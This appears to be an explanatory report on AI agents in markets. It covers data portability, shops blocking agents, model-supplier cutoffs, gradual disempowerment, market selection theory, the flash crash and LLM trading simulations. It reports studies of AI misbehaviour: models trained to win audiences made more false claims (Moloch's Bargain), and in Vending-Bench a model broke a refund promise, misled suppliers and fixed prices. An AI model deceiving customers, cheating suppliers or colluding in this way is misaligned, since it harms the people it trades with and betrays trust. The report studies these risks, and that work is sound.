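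An AI agent's memory, like a telephone number, can discourage a user from switching providers if he can't take it with him, and it is harder to move. European data protection law gives people a right to receive, in a machine-readable format, the personal data they have provided to a company. Regulators interpret this to include records of how someone used a service, but not the conclusions the company drew from them. A user could therefore take a list of his past orders to a new agent, but he might have no right to take the old agent's inference that he buys cheap wine for parties and good wine for his father. That inference may be what made the agent useful. Many assistants store such notes as ordinary text that a user can copy, but another model may interpret the same notes differently.

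### Which shops admit outside agents?

An agent that compares shops makes it easier to leave any one of them, if the shops let it in. Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company, in November 2025 over Comet, a browser whose agent can log in to a user's Amazon account and place orders. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* reports that a federal judge in California barred the agent from Amazon's site in March 2026, and that the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals overturned the order in August. The appeals court held that Amazon was unlikely to win under anti-hacking law because the user, not Perplexity, was "accessing" Amazon's computers.

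Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* explains that this conclusion depended on how Comet works. The user's browser communicates with Amazon, while the agent sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to click. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The judges limited their decision to the facts before them, so an agent that visits shops from its maker's servers might not get the same protection.

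Amazon soon asked again for a ban on Perplexity, and the court rejected the request on 10 September. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) quotes the August opinion's warning that a ban "would impair consumer choice". Amazon then amended its lawsuit to rely more on contract law. On 1 December a federal judge cut parts of the amended suit but let the claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed, as Eslinger (2026) reports in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*. The case remains undecided.

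Amazon can also keep agents out without a court order. In September it began blocking Muse, Meta's assistant, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the service. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon complained that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse cannot see passwords. Amazon also argued that a business should be free to decide whether to deal with an agent, much as a restaurant can decline to appear in a delivery app.

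That argument has some force, because trade by consent means the seller may refuse too. Agents can also make things worse for other people. The Paypers' *eBay limits third-party AI agent access* (2026) describes how users of Muse could have it repeatedly add second-hand goods on one site to a cart, which kept other buyers from getting them.

But large shops also have reason to exclude agents because agents don't look at advertisements. The Indian Express' *AI shopping agents could threaten Amazon and Walmart’s ad business* cites estimates that Amazon and Walmart receive 88 per cent of the $74.4 billion that brands spend on advertising with American retailers. Walmart opened its site to outside agents in October despite having this revenue to protect. It gives each agent a profile linked to the shopper's account, and the shopper can approve purchases or set a spending limit. This system deals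 with most of the security problem, so security alone seems a weak reason for a complete ban.

A shop can also exclude agents by accident. Engadget's *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* reports that Walmart's checks that visitors are human still sometimes stopped Muse. People whose agents are blocked can still shop there themselves, but they lose the easy comparison that would have made it simple to buy elsewhere. This would hardly matter if only a few small shops were closed to agents, but a comparison that excludes Amazon leaves out a large part of the market.

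### When the supplier wants to leave

Firms that build products on other companies' AI models also risk losing their suppliers. Cursor is a programming tool that lets developers choose among models from several companies. In August 2026 SpaceX, which had already absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, bought Cursor for $60 billion. Two weeks later, in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November and provide no new models before then. Its contract allowed it to cancel after a change of ownership. OpenAI said it could not trust SpaceX to respect its terms because Musk's companies had broken contracts before.

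Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, objected that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". But he also said that OpenAI's models handled only about 5 per cent of Cursor's traffic, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Developers could still have used OpenAI's models in Cursor through their own accounts or through Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services. Anthropic promised more computing power for its Claude models in Cursor, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*.

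OpenAI never carried out the cutoff. It extended the deadline, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*). Cursor, which SpaceX has renamed Grok Build, keeps its access. In return, OpenAI says it got stronger protections over how others may use its models and their outputs. If so, OpenAI's threat to leave gave its complaint more weight, as Hirschman would have expected. Cursor was also unusually well placed to survive a cutoff because it had built its product around a choice of models. A firm that sent all its work to OpenAI would have had a much weaker bargaining position.

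Suppliers also make customers switch models by retiring old ones. OpenAI gave businesses six months' notice that it would switch off GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 on 11 December 2026 (TecAdmin, *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026*, 2026). Versions that customers have trained further on their own data stop working on the same day. OpenAI charges by the token, a short piece of text. A firm that sends GPT-5 mini four million tokens and receives one million back pays $3. The same use would cost $9 with the recommended replacement, or 90 cents with a smaller new model that might not be good enough. Since the firm has to test a new model anyway, trying a competitor's as well takes relatively little extra work.

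Firms have more reason to try a competitor's model when it is nearly as good as the leader's. Since 2024 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each had a model at the top of widely used public rankings. Firms can also use open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with suitable hardware can run them. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best models overall. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had lagged American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. For routine office work, having a model that no supplier can switch off is worth a delay of either length. The delay may matter more to someone who bargains or trades against people with the newest model.

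Firms can avoid a supplier by switching to an open-weight model, but governments can restrict that option. Cursor built one of its coding models on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. UA.News' *Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models* reports that Cursor has since told two committees of the US House of Representatives that it would explore phasing out Chinese models. The committees proposed banning such models from federal systems and contracts. They noted that no American open model met the market's needs on price and performance, so some firms that complied would have to return to the suppliers they had wanted to avoid.

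### Withdrawal from society as a whole

Changing suppliers is much easier than changing countries, and hardly anyone can leave the economy. But people can withhold things that institutions need. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that this ability has been one of the main reasons institutions serve people at all. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that treats people badly enough therefore risks strikes, lost revenue and troops who refuse orders.

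Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could gradually remove companies' and governments' dependence on people. A company replaces some of its staff because an AI system does the work better or more cheaply, and competitors have to follow. A government does the same in its offices and its army, and collects more of its revenue from AI companies and less from wages. Each step may be sensible for whoever takes it, and none requires an AI system to rebel. But people's threats to withdraw lose force with each step. A general strike is a catastrophe for a government if people do 60 per cent of the country's work by value, but the government can wait for the strike to end if they do only 5 per cent.

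Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that people could rely on one part of society to fix problems in another. Companies with enough money can influence legislation and public opinion, which makes it harder for voters to restrain them through the state. They warn that people who lost influence over the economy, the state and culture together might never regain it.

One reply is that ownership can give people power. Someone with shares in AI companies would have an income without a job, and could still switch to another seller. Governments could spread this ownership widely, much as Alaska uses its oil fund to pay residents a yearly dividend. At present, though, a small minority owns most shares, and shareholders depend on a government to enforce their claims.

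Votes don't depend on having a job either. Pensioners in rich democracies mostly do no paid work, yet governments treat them generously, partly because so many of them vote. The law also protects young children and severely disabled people, who could not organise a strike. These groups are counterexamples to the idea that institutions look after only people whose work they need. But they live among workers who have parents and children and expect to grow old, so their treatment is limited evidence about a country where almost nobody works. Courts also rely on officials and police to carry out their rulings. If those jobs were automated, the systems might obey whoever controlled the software, even when a human official could have refused an unlawful order.

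Oil-rich states offer a partial test, because their governments can live on oil revenue and need less from their citizens. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross found that countries with more oil wealth tended to be less democratic. In a 2011 study, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found no evidence that growing dependence on oil made them more authoritarian. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. Even oil states need people to run their ministries and armies, so they don't test the extreme case of a government that doesn't need its people at all.

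The argument is persuasive that people would lose one kind of leverage, but it doesn't establish that votes, property and law would fail without it. Much may depend on whether people have secured those protections before their labour loses its value. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued in 2000 that elites in nineteenth-century Europe gave poorer men the vote because they feared revolution. If they are right, people without leverage may struggle to win new rights, but the rights they already have can last after the threat that produced them is gone.

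## Do profit and loss remove harmful agents?

A firm that keeps losing customers eventually runs out of money, while a firm that attracts them can afford to grow. Economists call this market selection, and it is one reason to think markets can work well even when the people in them make poor decisions. If it also worked on AI agents, nobody would have to identify the harmful ones in advance, because they would lose money and disappear.

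The economist Armen Alchian gave the classic version of this argument in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random. Only one road had petrol stations, so anyone who knew which one could predict where people would still be travelling after the others ran out of fuel. Those travellers would look wise, although they were only lucky. Similarly, firms that make a profit survive whatever their reasons for acting as they did, so an economist can often predict how an industry will change without assuming that its managers understand it.

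Alchian did not claim that the survivors would be especially good. A firm needs to make a profit to survive, but not the largest possible one, and it can do that by being slightly better than poor competitors. Long survival may also be luck. He cites a calculation by the French mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when its two players are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing.

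Milton Friedman drew a stronger conclusion in 1953, in a passage quoted in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008). He argued that businesses that act as if they were maximising their returns prosper and expand, while others lose resources, so economists can reasonably assume that firms maximise profit. The paper also describes a 1999 objection by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner. In their model, a firm that maximises the expected value of its dividends will almost surely fail eventually, whereas some firms that follow other rules may last forever. After a long time, practically all the surviving firms could be firms that did not maximise profit.

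### Profit and benefit

Even if losses remove unprofitable firms, the survivors benefit other people only where profit tracks benefit. Suppose two dye works sell the same cloth. One cleans its waste water and spends 10 on each roll. The other spends 8 and pours its waste into the river, which does 5 of damage per roll to people downstream. The polluter can undercut its rival until the clean firm closes, and the full cost of a roll, including the damage, then rises from 10 to 13. If the polluter had to pay for the damage, its own costs would be 13 and it would close instead.

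Profit and benefit can also diverge without pollution. In Blume and Easley's 2002 model, firms invest their own past earnings. Only profit-maximising firms survive, as Friedman expected, but the resulting economy is inefficient. So evidence that selection works on AI agents would not by itself show that it makes them benign.

### Do accurate traders end up with the money?

Economists have worked out the theory of selection most fully for financial markets, where the question is whether wealth moves to the traders with the most accurate beliefs. In 2000 Alvaro Sandroni proved that it does if traders are equally patient and markets are complete, meaning that people can trade a claim on every possible event. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended the result to any Pareto efficient allocation.

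A simple case from Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, shows how this works. Two traders bet on the weather every day by buying two securities, one that pays if it rains and one that pays if it stays dry. The true chance of rain is 0.6. One trader believes this, and the other thinks it is 0.7. Both have logarithmic utility, so a 10 per cent gain is worth as much to them when they are rich as when they are poor. With this utility, each trader divides his investment in proportion to his beliefs, so the accurate trader puts 60 per cent into the rain security and the mistaken one puts in 70 per cent.

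The price of the rain security is the average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth. If they start equally rich, it is 0.65. On a wet day the accurate trader gets back 0.60/0.65 of what he invested, a loss of about 8 per cent, and the mistaken trader gains the same amount. On a dry day the accurate trader gets back 0.40/0.35, a gain of about 14 per cent, at the mistaken trader's expense. Wet days are more common, but dry days move more money. The logarithm of the accurate trader's wealth relative to the other's grows on average by

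0.6 × ln(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.3) ≈ 0.0226

each day. Over 100 days this typically makes him nearly ten times as rich as the mistaken trader, and the price falls from 0.65 to about 0.61. Nobody has learned anything, but the price is more accurate because most of the money now belongs to someone who was right all along.

This process is slow and uncertain. The mistaken trader is ahead after the 100 days if it rains on 66 or more of them, which happens about 13 per cent of the time. After only ten days he is ahead 38 per cent of the time.

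Market selection can also favour a less accurate trader who is more patient, because patient traders spend less and reinvest more. If the accurate trader values tomorrow's consumption at 95 per cent of today's and the mistaken one values it at 97.5 per cent, the mistaken trader wins in the long run and the price settles at 0.7.

Selection can even make a good price worse. Suppose the true probability of an event is 0.6, and two equally rich traders believe it is 0.5 and 0.7. Their errors cancel, so the price starts at 0.6. But 0.5 is slightly closer to the truth than 0.7 by the measure that determines survival, so the trader who believes 0.5 eventually owns almost everything and the price moves to 0.5.

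### When mistaken traders survive

Real markets are incomplete, and Blume and Easley show that accurate traders may then lose their advantage. For example, suppose two workers can save money but cannot buy or sell insurance against losing their jobs. The one who greatly overestimates this risk will save more and probably end up richer. In a complete market, the accurate worker could sell the anxious one overpriced insurance and gradually acquire his savings. Tarek Coury and Emanuela Sciubba prove that incomplete markets select for a range of beliefs, some of which never become accurate, however patient the traders are.

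Financial economists call people who trade on mistaken beliefs or irrelevant signals noise traders. *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1989) explains why better-informed traders may not drive them out. Suppose noise traders have pushed a share's price well above its real value. A rational trader could bet on a fall, but if the noise traders become still more enthusiastic next month, he loses money before the price falls. This risk makes him bet less. The noise traders, who hold more of the risk they create, can earn higher returns on average than he does. Blume and Easley point out that this model can't show whether noise traders survive, because it fixes their numbers in advance.

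In *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets*, De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1991) model noise traders who misjudge how much returns vary and whose trades don't affect prices. For example, if shares return 6 percentage points a year more than a safe bond, with a standard deviation of 20 per cent, a cautious investor who understands this might keep half his wealth in shares. An equally cautious investor who thinks the variance is half its true size would put everything in shares. After allowing for the drag of volatility on compound growth, shares add about 2.5 per cent a year to the informed investor's wealth and 4 per cent to the mistaken one's. If both spend the same share of their wealth, the mistaken investor will typically be about four and a half times as rich as the informed one after a century.

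The trader with mistaken beliefs gets richer by taking a risk that he would refuse if he understood it. If people could trade insurance against large price swings, he would sell it too cheaply and lose money. Making markets more complete would therefore improve selection by impoverishing people whose beliefs are wrong. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) proposes a welfare standard under which restricting such trading can be better. The argument applies equally to people who delegate. A person whose agent believes 0.7 would lose his savings to people with better agents, and the more accurate price would do little to make up for his loss.

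### An economy that selects its agents

*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) used selection to improve a group of AI agents. Every agent runs on the same language model but has its own instructions, a fixed bid and an account of virtual money. At each step of a task, the agents that judge themselves suited to act enter an auction. The highest bidder acts, pays its bid to the agent that acted before it, and keeps any reward its action earns.

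Suppose a planner bids 2, a calculator bids 5, a checker bids 7, and a correct answer earns 10. The planner pays 2 to the system and receives 5 from the calculator. The calculator receives 7 from the checker, and the checker receives 10, so all three profit. If the answer is wrong, the checker loses 7 while the other two still profit. But a checker that keeps buying bad work goes bankrupt, and the agents producing that work then have no buyer. Money therefore flows back to the agents whose work leads to correct answers, without anyone judging each contribution.

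Agents also pay rent, which eventually removes the idle ones. The system deletes any agent whose balance falls below zero and replaces it with a new one whose instructions are meant to fix the old one's faults. Rich agents produce slightly altered copies of themselves. Each newcomer bids just above its rivals the first time it is eligible, so that the system tries it at least once.

On a standard set of mathematics problems, a group of agents built on a small Llama model improved from 15.9 to 57.0 per cent in its best run, but the average across runs was 43.9. The same model working alone has a published score of 51.9, so the group did worse on average than the single model. Its improvement was still large for agents that could each write only short passages. On a financial research task, the group averaged 52.5 per cent, against 45.0 for a single agent with access to all the tools.

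The researchers then removed parts of the system. On the financial task, the average fell only to 48.0 without the auction, but to 33.5 without copying rich agents and to 26.0 without repaired replacements for bankrupt ones. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from replacing and copying agents. *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026), an article from Harvard's Kempner Institute, reports that the groups had 10 to 17 agents and that the team still plans to compare them with single models given the same computing budget. Auctions may help more in other designs. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) reports that agents which wrote, checked and refined answers were more accurate, at a comparable cost, when they bid for each step than when a language model assigned the work.

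In Economy of Minds, the money ultimately comes from a reward for doing the task well. An agent can't earn that reward by persuading someone that a wrong answer is right. Most sellers can profit from persuasion, so the same kind of selection could have worse effects on them.

### Training for sales, votes and attention

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Another language model played 20 customers, voters or readers, who each compared two messages and chose one. El and Zou then trained each model on the winning messages. In one version, the model also learned to predict what the audience had thought of both messages.

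The table shows results for that version. Extra wins are the percentage points above a 50% win rate against the untrained model. False claims are the share of messages that a separate model judged to contain misrepresentation or disinformation.

| Task | Model | Extra wins | False claims before | False claims after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| | Llama | 5.9 | 2.28% | 2.60% |
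| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| | Llama | 4.9 | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| | Llama | 2.4 | 7.78% | 5.53% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to be truthful. Some relative increases were large, such as the 189 per cent rise in Qwen's social media disinformation, but Llama's 14 per cent rise in misrepresentation amounts to only about three more misleading pitches per thousand. In one misleading pitch, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone and the untrained model had left out the material.

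These results show that training for success can increase deception without anyone wanting it to, but they don't show that a model has to deceive to win. Llama's social media posts became more popular and less false at the same time, and Qwen's sales pitches became less honest for almost no gain. The gains may also carry over to people, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons.

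The simulated customers saw only the pitches. They never received the watch case, so they could not return it, warn others or avoid the seller next time. Real sellers face some of these penalties, and the resulting losses would normally discourage lying. But the penalties are weak when customers can't easily check a claim, and a voter or a reader may never find out that a statement was false. El and Zou's results are therefore most worrying for politics and news.

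### Agents that run shops

Anthropic has let its Claude models run a small shop in its offices with the help of Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. The shop lost money in the first trial, in 2025. Employees talked the agent into discounts and free goods, and it sold metal cubes below cost. In a second trial later that year, with newer models, better tools and stricter procedures, loss-making weeks became rare, although employees could still talk the agent into bad ideas.

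Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench, a simulation in which an agent manages a vending machine for a year, and a competitive version in which several agents sell at the same location. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 made more money than any previously tested model. It also promised a customer a refund and deliberately didn't pay it, misled suppliers to get lower prices, and persuaded competing agents to fix prices. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, and it sometimes appeared to know it was in a simulation, so it might behave differently in a real shop.

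Selection by profit would have closed the first office shop, whose main fault was being too generous to customers, and expanded the business that cheated them. A real vending company that withheld refunds and colluded on prices would risk complaints, lost suppliers and prosecution. With those costs included, the honest agent might have earned more.

### What copying changes

Alchian compared imitation in business to heredity in biology. Managers copy firms that do well, but they copy them imperfectly, and some of their mistakes turn out to be improvements. Imitation also takes time. A firm with 1 per cent of a market that grows 20 per cent a year faster than its rivals needs about 25 years to reach half the market. But an AI agent's instructions are text that anyone with access can copy exactly. If their use doubled every day relative to rival instructions, they would go from 1 per cent to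 half the market in a week.

Fast copying spreads good methods as well as bad ones, but it leaves less time to tell them apart. In the betting example, someone who copied whichever trader was ahead after ten days would copy the mistaken one 38 per cent of the time. The danger is greater when a method's losses are rare and large. An agent might earn $1 a week but have a 1 per cent chance each week of losing $200. It would lose about $1 a week on average, yet have an 82 per cent chance of going its first 20 weeks without a loss. If people choose agents by their 20-week records, this one will usually look like a success, and thousands of principals may be using it when the losses begin.

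An agent also has less to lose from bankruptcy than a shopkeeper does. A shopkeeper may lose his savings and reputation, and that prospect makes him careful. An agent in Economy of Minds loses only virtual money, and the system uses its failure to write a replacement. This lets the system experiment freely, which is useful when the worst result is a wrong answer to a practice problem. In a real market, the agent loses its principal's money or harms a stranger, who may have trouble finding anyone able to pay for the damage.

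Losses remove a harmful agent only if they fall on someone who can stop using it or change it. A principal who loses money may switch to another agent if he notices the loss. The company that supplies the model often charges by the token, so it earns the same fee from a bad trade as from a good one until customers leave. If the agent makes money for its principal by deceiving other people, neither the principal nor the supplier has a loss to react to, and other firms have a reason to copy it.

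## What happens when markets move faster than people can respond?

Losses correct an agent's behaviour only if somebody notices them and reacts before the agent does much more damage. How fast people need to react depends on how fast the agent acts.

Suppose a hotel guest has set the shower 10 degrees too cold, and each second he corrects half of the error he feels. If the water reached him at once, the error would shrink to 5 degrees, then 2.5, and soon vanish. But if the water takes five seconds to travel through the pipe, he will have the right setting after two seconds and still feel cold water, so he will keep turning the tap. The water ends up more than 20 degrees too hot, and his next correction makes it too cold by about twice as much.

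The error x follows x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−d), where k is the fraction corrected at each step and d is the delay in steps. The error dies out if k is between 0 and 2 sin(π/(4d + 2)). This upper limit is 2 with no delay, 1 with a delay of one step, and about 0.28 with a delay of five steps.

The delay here is measured in steps, so it can grow even if people respond as quickly as before. If a supervisor takes an hour to notice a mistake and the agents act once an hour, the delay is one step. If the agents start acting every 12 minutes, the delay is five steps, and correcting half of the observed error at each step now makes the error grow.

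The supervisor could make smaller corrections, but that may not be enough if errors compound, as when falling prices cause more selling. If an uncorrected error grows by a fraction g per step, no value of k will stabilise it once g reaches 1/d. This limit is 20 per cent per step with a delay of five steps, but only 0.1 per cent with a delay of 1,000. The guest would do better to turn the tap once and wait. A trading halt similarly makes a whole market wait so that people can catch up.

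### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of two American market regulators, the CFTC and SEC, reconstructs the best-known failure of this kind. The failure began with the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index. Investors were already nervous about Greek debt that day, and by 2:30 p.m. the offers to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion.

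At 2:32 a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. It used a program that aimed to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The sale took 20 minutes. In a similar earlier sale, the company had traded partly by hand and partly with programs that considered the price, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

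High-frequency traders, whose computers trade rapidly and hold little for long, were probably among the first buyers. They accumulated about 3,300 contracts and then started to sell. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they traded nearly 140,000 contracts. The fund's program sold faster because volume had risen, but much of that volume came from traders trying to resell the contracts. The price fell about 3 per cent in four minutes. Other traders bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

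Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The regulators compared this to passing a hot potato. Offers to buy had fallen to about $58 million, less than 1 per cent of the morning's level. The price dropped another 1.7 per cent in those few seconds.

At 2:45:28 an automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The rule applies when a chain of orders would otherwise move the price by more than a set limit, which for the E-mini was six index points, or a little over half a per cent. Traders could still place and cancel orders during the pause, and trading then resumed with an auction. Prices steadied and began to rise, and by 3:08 the E-mini had almost regained its earlier level.

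The fund's program kept selling until about 2:51. It had sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause, so it must have sold about 40,000 afterwards, while the price was rising. Buyers were therefore willing to absorb the sale once they had a few seconds to respond. We can't know whether they would have returned without the pause, but given the timing, the rule probably helped.

### When each firm pauses by itself

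Many firms' own trading systems stopped automatically that afternoon because prices had moved so far, but there was no common pause in trading individual companies' shares. The firms' staff had to work out whether the data were wrong, whether exchanges might later cancel trades, and whether there had been a catastrophe they hadn't heard about. Some firms went back to trading by hand, but with volume up nearly tenfold, they could follow only a few securities.

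Each firm had a good reason to stop, but together they removed many of the buyers while sell orders kept arriving. Some came from small investors who had placed stop-loss orders, which sell shares automatically if the price falls to a chosen level. When no real buyers were left, these orders were matched with placeholder quotes that dealers had posted only because they were required to quote. Some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000.

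Most prices were back to normal by about 3:00. After the market closed, the exchanges and the brokers' regulator agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities, all at least 60 per cent away from the 2:40 price. They did not cancel the trades of people who had sold at half the 2:40 price. Still, more than 98 per cent of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 changed hands within 10 per cent of their 2:40 price, and the main indices closed only about 3 per cent down.

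Automated trading had left the market without buyers within minutes, but people could repair most of the damage the same day because the exchanges had complete records and the power to cancel trades. If AI agents traded through ordinary websites, there would often be no complete record of the trades and nobody with the power to cancel them.

### Did high-frequency traders cause the crash?

In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined the records of every account that traded the E-mini on the day of the crash and the three days before. The relationship between high-frequency traders' holdings and price changes did not shift when prices collapsed. High-frequency traders and the slower market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000.

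High-frequency traders also tended to buy just before prices rose and sell just before they fell, including on calm days. In a 2014 version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that these traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it, by taking the last orders at each price before slower traders could reach them. In a calm market this speeds up price changes slightly, but in a market short of buyers it can deepen a fall. The programs helped to produce a crash while behaving as they had on calm days, so testing each one in normal conditions might not have revealed the danger.

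There is still some dispute about the causes. Two weeks after the crash, Duffy (2010) testified for the futures exchange's owner that its markets had "functioned properly". *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by one of the regulators' commissioners, found "no one culprit". Nanex, a market data firm, argued that the fund's program had only waited for buyers and never sold at whatever price was on offer, but Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen later found that half of the program's orders did sell at the market price. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty the next year, but he had switched off his program shortly before the steepest part of the fall.

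The fund's sale cannot be a complete explanation, because the market had absorbed two single-day sales at least as large in the previous 12 months. Neither coincided with a shortage of buyers like the one on 6 May, and at least one was much slower. The speed of the sale and the shortage of buyers therefore mattered more than the number of contracts.

### Price changes too fast to see

Much smaller crashes may happen all the time. In 2013 Neil Johnson and colleagues reported 18,520 sudden jumps and falls in share prices between 2006 and 2011, each lasting less than a second and a half. To count as a crash, a price had to fall at least ten times in a row, by more than 0.8 per cent in total. The pattern changed for events shorter than about 650 milliseconds, roughly the time a chess grandmaster needs to notice a threat to the king. Johnson and colleagues interpreted this as a shift from a market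 of people and machines to one in which only machines interact.

Other researchers found a simpler explanation for many such events. Anton Golub and colleagues attributed them to orders that sweep rapidly through all the offers on one exchange, which American rules allow in certain conditions. In 2018 Tobias Braun and colleagues found that a single large order accounted for most of the price change in at least 60 per cent of the cases they studied. Such an order can move a price in a millisecond without any other program reacting to it. Johnson's figures therefore show that prices often move too fast for people to intervene, but they don't measure how often machines drive one another into a crash.

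### Pauses and periodic auctions

After 2010 American regulators introduced trading pauses for individual shares. The present rule, Limit Up-Limit Down, has applied since 2013. It stops a large company's shares from trading more than about 5 per cent above or below their recent average price. If the price stays at that limit for 15 seconds, trading in the shares pauses for five minutes. A separate rule pauses the whole stock market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7 per cent, which happened on four days in March 2020.

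Halts can also cause the rush they are meant to prevent. China introduced a halt for its whole stock market in January 2016 and abandoned it after four trading days, because investors hurried to sell before trading stopped. Halting securities one at a time can make related securities hard to price. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges imposed almost 1,300 such halts, many on funds that hold baskets of shares, and traders struggled to value a fund when some of the shares it held were not trading.

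In 2015 Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed slowing every trade slightly instead of stopping the market in emergencies. They studied the E-mini and a fund that tracks the same index. When the price of one moves, the price of the other is briefly out of date. As firms spent heavily on speed, the typical opportunity to profit from this shrank from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 in 2011, but it stayed about as profitable.

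Suppose good news arrives while a dealer is still offering to sell at the old price. The dealer tries to withdraw the offer while nine other traders try to accept it. If all ten are equally fast, the dealer loses the race nine times in ten, and it will charge ordinary customers more to cover its losses. Budish and colleagues propose that the exchange collect orders for a short time, such as a tenth of a second, and then match them all at a single price. The nine traders would have to outbid one another, so the price would rise to reflect the news and being first would gain them nothing. Bansal and colleagues found a similar advantage for speed among shopping agents, which mostly accepted the first proposal they received.

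Such auctions are practical, and Taiwan's stock exchange held one every few seconds until 2020. But they don't give people time to think. At a tenth of a second apart, 7,800 auctions would have taken place during the 13 minutes of falling prices in 2010. In the 2014 version of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues instead recommend more frequent short pauses, each followed by an auction, like the pause that ended the fall in the E-mini.

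### Language models in a simulated crash

Today's trading agents based on language models are much slower than high-frequency traders, but they can still sell faster than people can buy. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, Wang and Saxena (2026) measured how three models from the GPT, DeepSeek and Gemini families would trade, then put the models' decisions into a simulated market.

Each model managed 300 shares in a real company. When the models saw an unsourced headline that regulators were investigating the company, DeepSeek and Gemini always sold, and GPT sold 77 per cent of the time. When they sold, they nearly always sold everything. Wang and Saxena also showed them a fake press release that in 2000 had cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion of its market value within 16 minutes. All three models sold every time they saw it.

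Another test used the false report that hackers posted from the Associated Press's Twitter account in 2013. When the message named Barack Obama, as the original had, Gemini sold in only 28 per cent of cases, and most of its other replies identified the hoax. When the message said "the President" instead, Gemini sold in 96 per cent of cases. It apparently recognized the old hoax but did not apply the same caution to similar news. GPT almost always held its shares, usually on the grounds that the report was unconfirmed.

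The simulated agents made one decision every four minutes, because a widely used trading system took at least that long. The market also contained traders who knew the share's true value of $100 and bought when it was cheaper. When an ordinary seller sold 120,000 shares over ten minutes, the price fell by 2.6 per cent. After the fake headline, 400 agents, who together held at most 120,000 shares, sold within about four minutes, and the price fell by almost 10 per cent.

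The table gives the average deepest fall with 400 agents using DeepSeek's decisions. The "ordinary sale" is the sale of 120,000 shares, and the "outside crash" is a larger and faster sale designed to resemble the 2010 crash.

| Safeguard | Fake headline | Ordinary sale | Outside crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents with no safeguard | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
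| Exchange pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Second source needed for news | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Loss limit that stops the agent | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Automatic freeze after a sharp fall | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The exchange pause, modelled on Limit Up-Limit Down, never started in the headline runs, because the average price used to set its limit fell along with the current price. Suppose a share falls steadily from $100 to $92 in four minutes. Its average price over the past five minutes is then $96.80, and a limit 5 per cent below that is $91.96, so the share has lost 8 per cent of its value without reaching the limit.

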